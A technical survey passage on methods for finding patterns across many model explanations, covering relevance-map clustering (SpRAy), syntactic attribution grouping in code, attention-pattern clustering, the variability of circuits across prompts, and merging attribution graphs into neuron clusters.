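A small set of explanations can also apply to cases outside the sample it came from. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) selected explanations on one part of each of two tabular datasets and evaluated them on another part. Explanations selected for coverage applied to a much larger share of the new cases than randomly selected ones did, at the same level of precision.

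SP-LIME is harder to use with language models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that SP-LIME needs a LIME explanation for every case and assumes that the model assigns each text to a class. A language model that writes a 100-token answer makes 100 predictions, each with its own attributions.

### Clustering relevance maps

Clustering keeps all the cases and groups those with similar explanations, so it could in principle separate the film reviews from the car reviews. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to cluster explanations of image classifiers' predictions.

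SpRAy starts with a relevance map for each image, which scores every pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by passing the output score back through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output score. SpRAy then shrinks all the maps to a common size, so each position refers to the same region of every image.

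The next step is a graph that connects similar maps. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. From the matrix of similarities, S, SpRAy computes the graph Laplacian:

L = I − D⁻¹S

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which Lv = λv for some non-zero vector v. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates how many well-separated groups the graph contains.

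Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The large jump after the second value, called the eigengap, suggests two clusters. If all four maps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which suggests only one cluster. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each map a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm uses to group the maps.

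Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters among the images of horses. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag is a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. They called relying on the tag a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

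SpRAy also revealed that a different network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make images square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected relevance maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which provided evidence beyond the cluster itself.

The source tag produced two clusters because SpRAy separated portrait from landscape photographs. The classifier used the same cue in both, but resizing the maps to a common size presumably put the tag in different places. SpRAy compares where relevance falls, so it can split one strategy into several clusters and could merge two strategies that use the same region.

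In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) note that the original procedure still required a lot of manual analysis, and that most applications had involved only hundreds of images. They extended the procedure to ImageNet, which has over a million images.

More recent results are mixed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature, such as the opacity of a watermark, correlated with the correct class. Four of the datasets had symmetric and asymmetric versions. In the symmetric version, the correlation held for 98% of images in both classes, leaving 8 exceptions per class among 800 training images. In the asymmetric version, one class had few exceptions and the other was evenly split.

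Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups for four of the nine resulting datasets. These included three of the four symmetric versions but only one of the four asymmetric ones, which suggests that SpRAy struggles with very small groups. It failed on both versions of the dataset where the irrelevant feature was a person's gender, which is harder to detect in a photograph than a watermark. Some of the successes also took extensive tuning of the network layer, the number of eigenvectors and the clustering algorithm. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the irrelevant feature could have found the same clusters. If researchers try many settings without knowing what to look for, some may produce neat clusters by chance, so a test like the one with the Ferrari is essential.

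### Why text is harder to align

Shrinking maps to a common size works reasonably well for photographs, because the subject is often near the middle and a source tag is in a corner. Prompts differ in length and have no such layout. The seventh token of one question has no relationship to the seventh token of another, and squeezing 40 tokens into the space of 10 would blend unrelated words.

Researchers can avoid this by giving each word in the vocabulary its own position in the vector, but then different words with the same role don't match. For example, a model might get two unit conversion questions wrong, "How many kilometres is 5 miles?" and "Convert 3 pounds to grams." If the attributions fell mainly on "kilometres" and "miles" in the first question and on "pounds" and "grams" in the second, the vectors would have almost nothing in common, even if the failures had the same cause. The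 word "unpredictable" would also have the same position in film and car reviews, despite its different roles.

Mapping all four units to a category like "unit of measurement" would make the two failures match. But someone has to choose the categories, and anyone who thinks of this category has already guessed much of the explanation.

### Syntactic categories in code

Input attributions are easier to combine across a dataset of code because a parser can label every token by its grammatical role. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels in a method called CodeQ. To explain a token that the model produced, CodeQ starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most increases the produced token's probability, until the selected tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. Models don't normally see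 text with most of its tokens missing, so Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on text with random gaps. The explanations therefore describe the fine-tuned model, which may behave differently from the original.

CodeQ then replaces tokens with categories, such as "conditionals" for "if". This turns a grid of influences between tokens, whose size varies by program, into a grid of influences between categories, whose size is fixed. Khati and colleagues combined these grids for 12,000 Python sequences generated by codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model. The sequences came from 400 prompts in four formats, with 30 samples per prompt.

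Khati and colleagues argue that the categories capture genuine reasoning patterns because the entropy of the explanations fell by about half, from 18–21 bits to about 10. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over its possible values. But merging values never increases entropy, and usually reduces it even when the categories are meaningless. If 1,000 tokens are equally common, their entropy is 9.97 bits. Assigning them at random to ten equal categories reduces it to 3.32 bits, a drop of 67%. To show that the syntactic categories reduce entropy more than meaningless ones would, Khati and colleagues would need to compare them with a random partition of the same tokens.

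The paper's main finding is that the model relies much more on shallow syntax than on program logic, but the counts behind this finding may mostly reflect what Python programs contain. With one prompt format, the selected tokens included about 69,100 from a broad "structural" category in each trial, but only 261 from loops. These are raw counts, and loops are rare in code, so this is the same base-rate problem as with the negations in the 550 questions. When the model did use loop tokens, their median influence was higher than that of structural tokens (0.092 compared with 0.064).

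Khati and colleagues also grouped tokens by their place in the surrounding code. They did this for BART-large, which they fine-tuned to write tests for Java methods. The method being tested had the most influence on average (0.5), followed by method signatures (0.22) and the class (0.14). This is plausible, since a good test depends mainly on what the method does.

In one study, 37 participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. Their choices overlapped little with CodeQ's. The Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for tests. People may not know what influences a model, so this doesn't show that CodeQ's explanations are wrong.

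Categories also discard details that can matter. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping removes the order of tokens, so `a > b` and `b > a` look the same. The mapping would also hide the cause of Gemma-3-27B's error with `randomNum`, because `max`, `min`, `a` and `b` are all identifiers.

### Attention patterns in repeated Java completions

Researchers can also use syntax to find many cases of the same task. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, searched Java files for places where a model could fill in a particular kind of token, such as a number, an operator or a closing bracket. They used three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and files not in the models' training data. Every context was 256 tokens long. Each task had 10,000 cases, half of which the model completed correctly.

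For each case, they recorded the attention pattern of every attention head, a grid that shows how much each position draws on each earlier position. The pattern shows where a head takes information from but not how much that information affects the output, so it is weaker evidence of influence than the effect of removing a token. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of these grids and used it to compress each grid into 512 numbers. They then clustered the patterns of each head separately. Each case became a list of cluster labels, one per head, which made the cases directly comparable.

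Some clusters had diagonal bands, which earlier research had linked to heads that copy from similar earlier text. Others had vertical lines or square blocks. Katzy and colleagues also ran the models on random tokens to see whether the heads would produce such patterns regardless of the input. The squares disappeared, but one of the remaining patterns closely resembled the diagonal bands. A diagonal band is therefore weak evidence that a head is doing something specific to the code, while a square is more promising. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, so they didn't establish how often each one appears by chance.

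They then tried to predict from the cluster labels whether a completion was correct. Guessing would be right half the time. Their predictors were 55–60% accurate for identifiers, Boolean values and strings, and just over 70% accurate for line endings in the largest model. The patterns contain some information about errors, but not enough to identify most of them reliably.

As a causal test, they switched off the heads that mattered most to the predictor. For line endings in the largest model, this raised the number of correct completions by up to 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. The gain could be much smaller in ordinary use, because half of the 2,000 cases were failures by design. If a model usually gets line endings right, switching off heads can fix fewer errors and could break more answers that were already correct.

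The test also doesn't show which heads cause errors. Accuracy improved whether the researchers switched off heads associated with wrong completions or heads associated with correct ones. They suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this. When they switched off too many of these heads, in some cases a few hundred, the model got every completion wrong.

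Katzy and colleagues present the method as a way to find heads worth studying, rather than as an explanation of what the heads do. The method would be difficult to extend to ordinary language, because sentences are much more ambiguous to parse than code.

### Different steps from the same inputs

Even perfectly aligned attributions leave out the steps between input and output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used features for Texas as an intermediate step. An attribution to the prompt might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't include Texas, because that word isn't in the prompt. A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin could have the same attributions. Similarly, all four digits of 36 + 59 matter whether a model carries the 1 or, like Haiku, combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, so high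 scores for all four wouldn't show which method the model used.

A cluster of prompts with matching attributions can therefore contain several different computations. Adding more prompts wouldn't separate them, because every attribution lacks the same information. Calculating relevance at a deeper layer, as Delzer and Bender did, helps somewhat because it can distinguish concepts that overlap in the image. But it still only lists what mattered at that layer and leaves out the connections between layers.

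## Grouping inputs by the circuits that process them

Circuits include the connections between layers, so they could in principle distinguish computations that look the same in input attributions. But averaging edge scores into one circuit assumes that the model processes every example in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption and found signs that a single task can involve several mechanisms. Other researchers have found circuits that look different but do the same thing, so comparing edges isn't enough to tell whether two circuits differ in what they do.

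### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues began with datasets for which the assumption is almost certainly false, because each one mixed two of these tasks:

- arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 ="
- entity binding, which asks what a box contains after a list like "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C"
- indirect object identification, which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
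- sequence completion, which means continuing a repeated list of names

They found a circuit for each task separately and another for a half-and-half mixture, always keeping the top 5% of edges. For arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with edge scores from EAP-IG, the results were:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
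|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit explains the other task, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for them. The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, and the makeup of its edges suggests that it contains both mechanisms. Of those edges, 15% occur only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has plenty of room for two mechanisms. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's scores on the two tasks could easily conclude that one mechanism handles both.

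The tasks don't need to be equally common. When 30% of the examples involved indirect objects and the rest were sequence completion, the circuit found on the mixture in GPT-2 Small was 88% as faithful on indirect objects as the circuit found on that task alone. Averaging could still hide a mechanism that handles only a few examples.

This merging doesn't always happen. It occurred in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, but in seven of nine with plain edge attribution patching. With the plain method, the circuit for the same mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured arithmetic. A circuit with a high faithfulness score may therefore contain one mechanism or several.

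### Variants of the same task

Researchers rarely mix arithmetic with questions about boxes, so it matters more whether a single task can hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks and compared variants that differed in one respect. For example, Mary and John became "Person X" and "Person Y", or the question asked about the last box in a list of eight instead of the first. They found a circuit for each variant and ran a transfer test, which checks whether an explanation found on one group of inputs still holds on another. The transfer from variant *i* to variant *j* fails if

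f(circuit *i*, prompts *j*) < f(circuit *j*, prompts *j*) − noise floor

where f is faithfulness. Both scores use the same prompts, so the transferred circuit isn't penalised if variant *j* is hard to explain. To set the noise floor, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a single circuit's score varied. Counting each pair once per model, they got these results:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
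|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters, and neither circuit transferred to the other's inputs in any of the three models. In GPT-2 Small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters circuit scored 0.83. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit scored 0.73.

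Some of the seven were close to the noise floor, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. That shortfall was 5.9 points, and the noise floor was 5.3. The noise floor is also too low for this purpose, because it only reflects the choice of test prompts and not how much the circuit itself would change if the researchers found it again using new examples.

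Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism might contain the other, or that the two might partly overlap. One of the circuits might also be poor. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for sentences that mention Mary first scored 0.52 on sentences that mention John first, while those sentences' own circuit scored 0.85. But the Mary-first circuit scored only 0.59 on Mary-first sentences. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence for different mechanisms.

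Edge overlap is also inconclusive. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.026, because they share about 0.25% of all edges and cover 9.75% between them. The median was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's examples had a similarity of 0.58, so 0.54 is about what we would expect from a single mechanism, and 0.45 is only moderately lower.

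### Clustering examples by their edge scores

Unlike *ADAG*, which groups features within a graph, Rai and colleagues group whole prompts. Their procedure works like this:

1. Score every edge separately for each example. This gives a vector with tens of thousands of numbers for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama.
2. Binarise the vector. The smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score gets ones, and all other edges get zeros.
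3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples with *k*-means. This assigns each example to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

They choose *k* with the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be if the points were spread evenly over the same range.

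Splitting a dataset can create apparent structure even if the groups are meaningless. Suppose we find two circuits and explain each example with whichever fits it better. If each circuit scores 0.7 or 0.9 on any example, independently and with equal probability, both average 0.8, but the better of the two averages 0.85. Rai and colleagues therefore compared their clusters with a random partition of the examples into groups of the same sizes.

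The clusters clearly beat the random partition on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained examples of only one task. GPT-2 Small had four clusters for indirect objects and three for sequence completion, and the circuits for one task scored close to zero on almost all examples of the other. As expected, the circuits from the random partition worked on both tasks, because each random group contained examples of both.

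This was a fairly easy test, however. Sentences about giving someone a drink look nothing like repeated lists of names, so grouping the prompts by their wording would probably have worked too. That grouping would be a more demanding baseline than a random partition, which can't rule out that the edge scores merely reflect the wording.

Variants of one task were harder to separate. The gap statistic gave a median of ten clusters for datasets with only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set *k* to the true number of variants, which researchers wouldn't know in practice. With *k* set this way, the clusters matched the variants well for the seven pairs with no transfer. All the indirect object examples and 87–99% of the entity binding examples were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

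The circuits from these clusters separated the variants less reliably. Different circuits explained different variants in four of the seven pairs and, more weakly, in a fifth. The random partition also separated the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

Neat clusters also appeared where the transfer tests found no difference. In Llama, one cluster for sequence completion contained 200 prompts, 199 of them of the simplest kind, in which the last name alone determines the next one. But the circuit for these prompts scored 0.84 and 0.89 on the two harder variants, the same as those variants' own circuits. The edge scores reflected some difference between the prompts, but it did not affect which circuit worked.

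### Why circuits vary

Before treating two groups' circuits as different, we need to know how much circuits vary for other reasons. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examine how circuits change with the examples sampled and the wording of the prompt, and why faithfulness varies so much from one example to the next.

Drawing new examples of the same kind can change the circuit, partly because EAP-IG's scores are imprecise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path between two inputs, even if most of the change happened where the gradient was small. Wu and colleagues use conductance instead, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

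EAP-IG score ≈ total change in activation × average gradient

conductance ≈ sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in activation during the step)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.2 while the gradient is 3, then by 0.8 while the gradient is 1. The output rises by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is also the conductance. EAP-IG would multiply the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 2, giving 2. Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much the output changes when each one is patched, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. They also compared circuits across several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, and those found with conductance overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

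Faithfulness also varies widely between individual examples, mostly because it is defined as the change in the circuit's behaviour between two inputs divided by the change in the full model's. If the full model's behaviour changes by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, faithfulness is 0.75. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, they still differ by 0.2, but faithfulness is 21. For one sentence in GPT-2 Small, the distance from a perfect score of 1 reached about 20, though it was small for most sentences with the same template. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually come from examples on which the full model's behaviour hardly changes. In these examples, importance is also spread over more edges, so a circuit of a fixed size leaves out a larger share of it.

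This is a reason to be cautious about maps of how well each circuit explains each example, which Rai and colleagues used to evaluate their clusters. A circuit could score very badly on some examples just because the denominator is tiny. For a similar reason, they excluded a 137th pair of variants, whose noise floor was about 122 points.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. When the researchers patched one circuit that was supposed to encourage plural verbs, it encouraged singular verbs on a different prompt. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people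 can phrase any task in countless ways.

They also considered whether a model with very few non-zero weights would be forced to use one circuit for every template. In models trained this way, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, so the extra overlap may only mean that each component has more functions.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar dependence on templates in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching, and found that the circuits for indirect object identification form "prompt families". But Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that Franco and Tassis's team didn't test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts.

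### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues present the strongest evidence that circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same. They used a copying task in which a prompt lists 16 words and then repeats the first five, and the model must predict the sixth. The prompts differed only in how common their words were in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and a control condition sampled words according to their frequency. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Running it on five Pythia models, with three sets of prompts per condition, produced 75 circuits.

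In all five models, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically significant. To test whether the circuits were specialised, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared only in one band's circuit. The added edges helped with other bands' words nearly as much as with their own band's in Pythia-1.4b, raising accuracy by 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points respectively. The ratio of these gains, called transfer efficiency, was 97%. In the other models, it ranged from 81% to 96%.

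The supposedly specialised edges were also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three runs. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own. In all but the smallest model, which is bad at the task, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuits.

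Redundancy can explain these results. Suppose that edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC discards whichever edge it tests first, because removing it makes almost no difference, and keeps the other, which is now essential. Testing the edges in a different order can therefore produce a different circuit that also works, even though the model hasn't changed. When two paths are almost equally good, small differences in the data can determine which one survives. Consistent with this, EAP-IG ranked most of the band-specific edges below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size and the common edges well above it.

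Conversely, shared edges don't guarantee a shared computation. Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that one attention head can carry different signals for different templates while keeping its general role.

A test that could never detect a difference would also find that the circuits are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules and used the first token to indicate which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt apart from the query token and look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of the ten models, they confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Switching off the attention heads in the last three layers disrupted copying but not the table, and switching off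 the MLP layers did the opposite. They then ran their usual tests on these six models:

| Comparison | Edge overlap within a condition | Edge overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the two rules. Overlap between conditions also fell sharply, so edges contain some information about mechanisms. But we have to compare the overlap between two groups with the overlap between repeated runs on one group. In Pythia-1.4b, the overlap between bands is low, at 0.366, but repeated runs reach only 0.385.

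This control has limits. The models had only four layers, and the two rules were designed to be very different, so subtler differences in a large model could go unnoticed. The method also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test could miss the difference.

### How far the findings conflict

The findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the prompt's structure. Rai and colleagues changed names to letters, added people to a sentence or asked about a different box. A model could easily use the same mechanism for rare and common words but different mechanisms for names and letters.

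The same applies to subject–verb agreement. When Makou and colleagues varied the frequency of the nouns, transfer efficiency was 94–99%. Wu and colleagues varied the template and found almost no overlap between two groups of circuits. The lack of overlap could reflect two mechanisms, or each template could consistently favor one of several equivalent paths. The case where a patched circuit had the opposite of its intended effect supports the first explanation, but it is only one case. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would provide much better evidence.

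Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests, which makes redundancy a less convincing objection to their seven pairs with no transfer. If two circuits were different selections from equivalent paths, each should work on the other's prompts. Finding several circuits for each variant would still be a useful check on whether the failures persist. The evidence from the 86 pairs with one-way transfer is more doubtful. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges, which rules out that explanation for their results, but their circuits still differed in quality.

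Successful transfer isn't conclusive either. The circuit for arithmetic and entity binding worked on both tasks because it contained edges from both mechanisms. Successful transfer is more informative if the circuit is small and comes from only one of the groups.

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, even those the algorithm rejected. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the common edges this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected edges alone. A transfer test that leaves so much of the model intact could make very different circuits look interchangeable.

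An interchange intervention doesn't require choosing edges. Researchers copy the model's internal state at some point from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then check whether the output changes to match the first prompt's answer. Makou and colleagues swapped states between frequency bands at the final token. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band were no more successful.

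This is good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer, because the researchers measured success at the layer where swaps worked best. In three of the five models, that layer was at or next to the end of the network, where the model has nearly finished its computation. Swapping an intermediate step would better test whether two groups share a mechanism.

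Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, come closer to this. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task, like "cities". On average, 73% of these heads for a given task appeared with both styles of prompt. Copying the heads' average activations into a prompt that contained only "Japan:" improved accuracy by similar amounts whichever style the activations came from. Activations from a related task, such as naming currencies, didn't have the same effect.

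Two very different ways of asking a question can therefore share at least one step. The 73% figure depends on a loose definition, since a head counts if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten words describes the task. The heads account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other steps could still differ.

Yang and colleagues also found that these heads were less active when the model answered incorrectly, and that strengthening them corrected some of the errors. This is a problem for grouping failures by circuit, because right and wrong answers could involve the same components at different strengths. Binarised edge scores would hide much of that difference, because they record only whether an edge counts as important.

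### Consistency and specificity

How similar two circuits look also depends on the units they are made of. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single MLP neurons, across five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. Each example's circuit contained the 10% of units with the highest scores, and each task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

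They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they switched off the task's own circuit, recorded how far accuracy on the task fell, and subtracted the average fall from switching off other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG scores, they found:

| Units | Median consistency | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
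| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components are very consistent, but mostly because they contain the same general-purpose components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as switching off its own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but the circuits for two examples of the same task may share few neurons.

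Grouping by circuit can make unrelated examples look alike if the units are coarse, or hide the similarity between related ones if the units are too fine. Edges between components may be a reasonable compromise. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, while the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components. This finer division might help explain why Rai and colleagues could separate tasks so cleanly. Sparse autoencoder features don't seem to avoid the trade-off. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

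The scoring method can affect a circuit even more than the task does. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the score with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The contrast between components and neurons remained, but the circuits changed. For whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Clusters based on one method's scores might therefore disappear with another's. Researchers could check this by grouping the same examples with both methods and counting how many pairs of examples stay together.

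## Merging attribution graphs from many prompts

Unlike circuits, attribution graphs have no common layout across prompts. Each node is a feature at one token position, so a feature that responds to Texas might appear at the sixth token in one graph, at the tenth in another and nowhere in a third. Pruning makes this worse, since a feature near the cut-off can be removed on one prompt and kept on the next.

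The graphs are also large. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, usually contains 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. Much of the work is sorting features into supernodes, groups of features that seem to do the same job. To merge graphs, researchers have to recognise when the same feature appears in different prompts and when different features do the same job.

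### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* forms its groups from many prompts at once. The method works with any kind of feature, but the main experiments use single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, it keeps the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. Each of these neurons then gets an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

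- The **input attributions** are how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation.
- The **output contributions** are how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate next token.

The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at the text around the tokens where it is most active, and at the tokens it directly promotes. This can miss causes and effects at more distant tokens. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

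Profiles from different prompts still can't be compared directly, because their tokens and candidate answers differ. The method therefore compares two neurons only within a prompt, where both profiles refer to the same tokens. Each comparison produces a single number, which is easy to average across prompts.

### Similarity over several prompts

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposite directions. Suppose that neuron F gets 3 units of its activation from "capital" and 4 from "Dallas", while neuron G gets 4 and 3. Their input similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The method calculates an output similarity in the same way, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

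similarity in one prompt = 2ab / (a + b)

Here *a* is the input similarity and *b* is the output similarity. The overall similarity is the average over the prompts in which both neurons survived pruning. With made-up values for the output similarities and for a second prompt, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
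| Dallas | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In the Los Angeles prompt, the neurons respond to similar tokens but push the answer in different directions. An ordinary mean would still count them as slightly similar, while the harmonic mean is zero if either similarity is zero or less.

Averaging only over shared prompts fails to account for how many prompts each average is based on. Two neurons that appear together in a single prompt, with a similarity of 0.9, therefore count as more alike than two neurons that appear together in every prompt with an average similarity of 0.7.

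Two neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, which matters more for finding reasoning patterns. Neurons for Texas and California could play the same part in two questions, as the step between the city and the capital. If they never survive pruning in the same prompt, the formula can't detect this, although clustering might still connect them through other neurons. The results for the state-capitals questions are consistent with this limitation. The researchers divided the neurons into 64 clusters, and many of these belong to a single place, with labels such as "Dallas Texas" and "Las Vegas Nevada". A reader can see that these clusters have parallel roles, but the method doesn't identify the parallel.

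The researchers group the neurons by spectral clustering and choose the number of clusters by hand. With 64 clusters, the average silhouette score was 0.19, so the groups were only loosely separated. Ordinary *k*-means on the combined profiles did worse, at 0.02. Within its clusters, 10.3% of neuron pairs had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 0.0% for the harmonic mean. One variant had a higher silhouette score, 0.27, but very uneven clusters. The researchers didn't compare any of these with a random partition of the neurons.

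### Explainers and simulators

*ADAG* describes a cluster by averaging the profiles of its neurons and giving the result to a language model called the explainer. For the input side, the explainer receives the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted and writes a description such as "the word 'capital'". A second model, the simulator, receives the description and the prompts without the highlighting, and predicts a score for every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real token scores. The output side works the same way with candidate next tokens. The method generates several descriptions, keeps the highest-scoring one for each side, and has another model shorten the pair to a label of one to three words.

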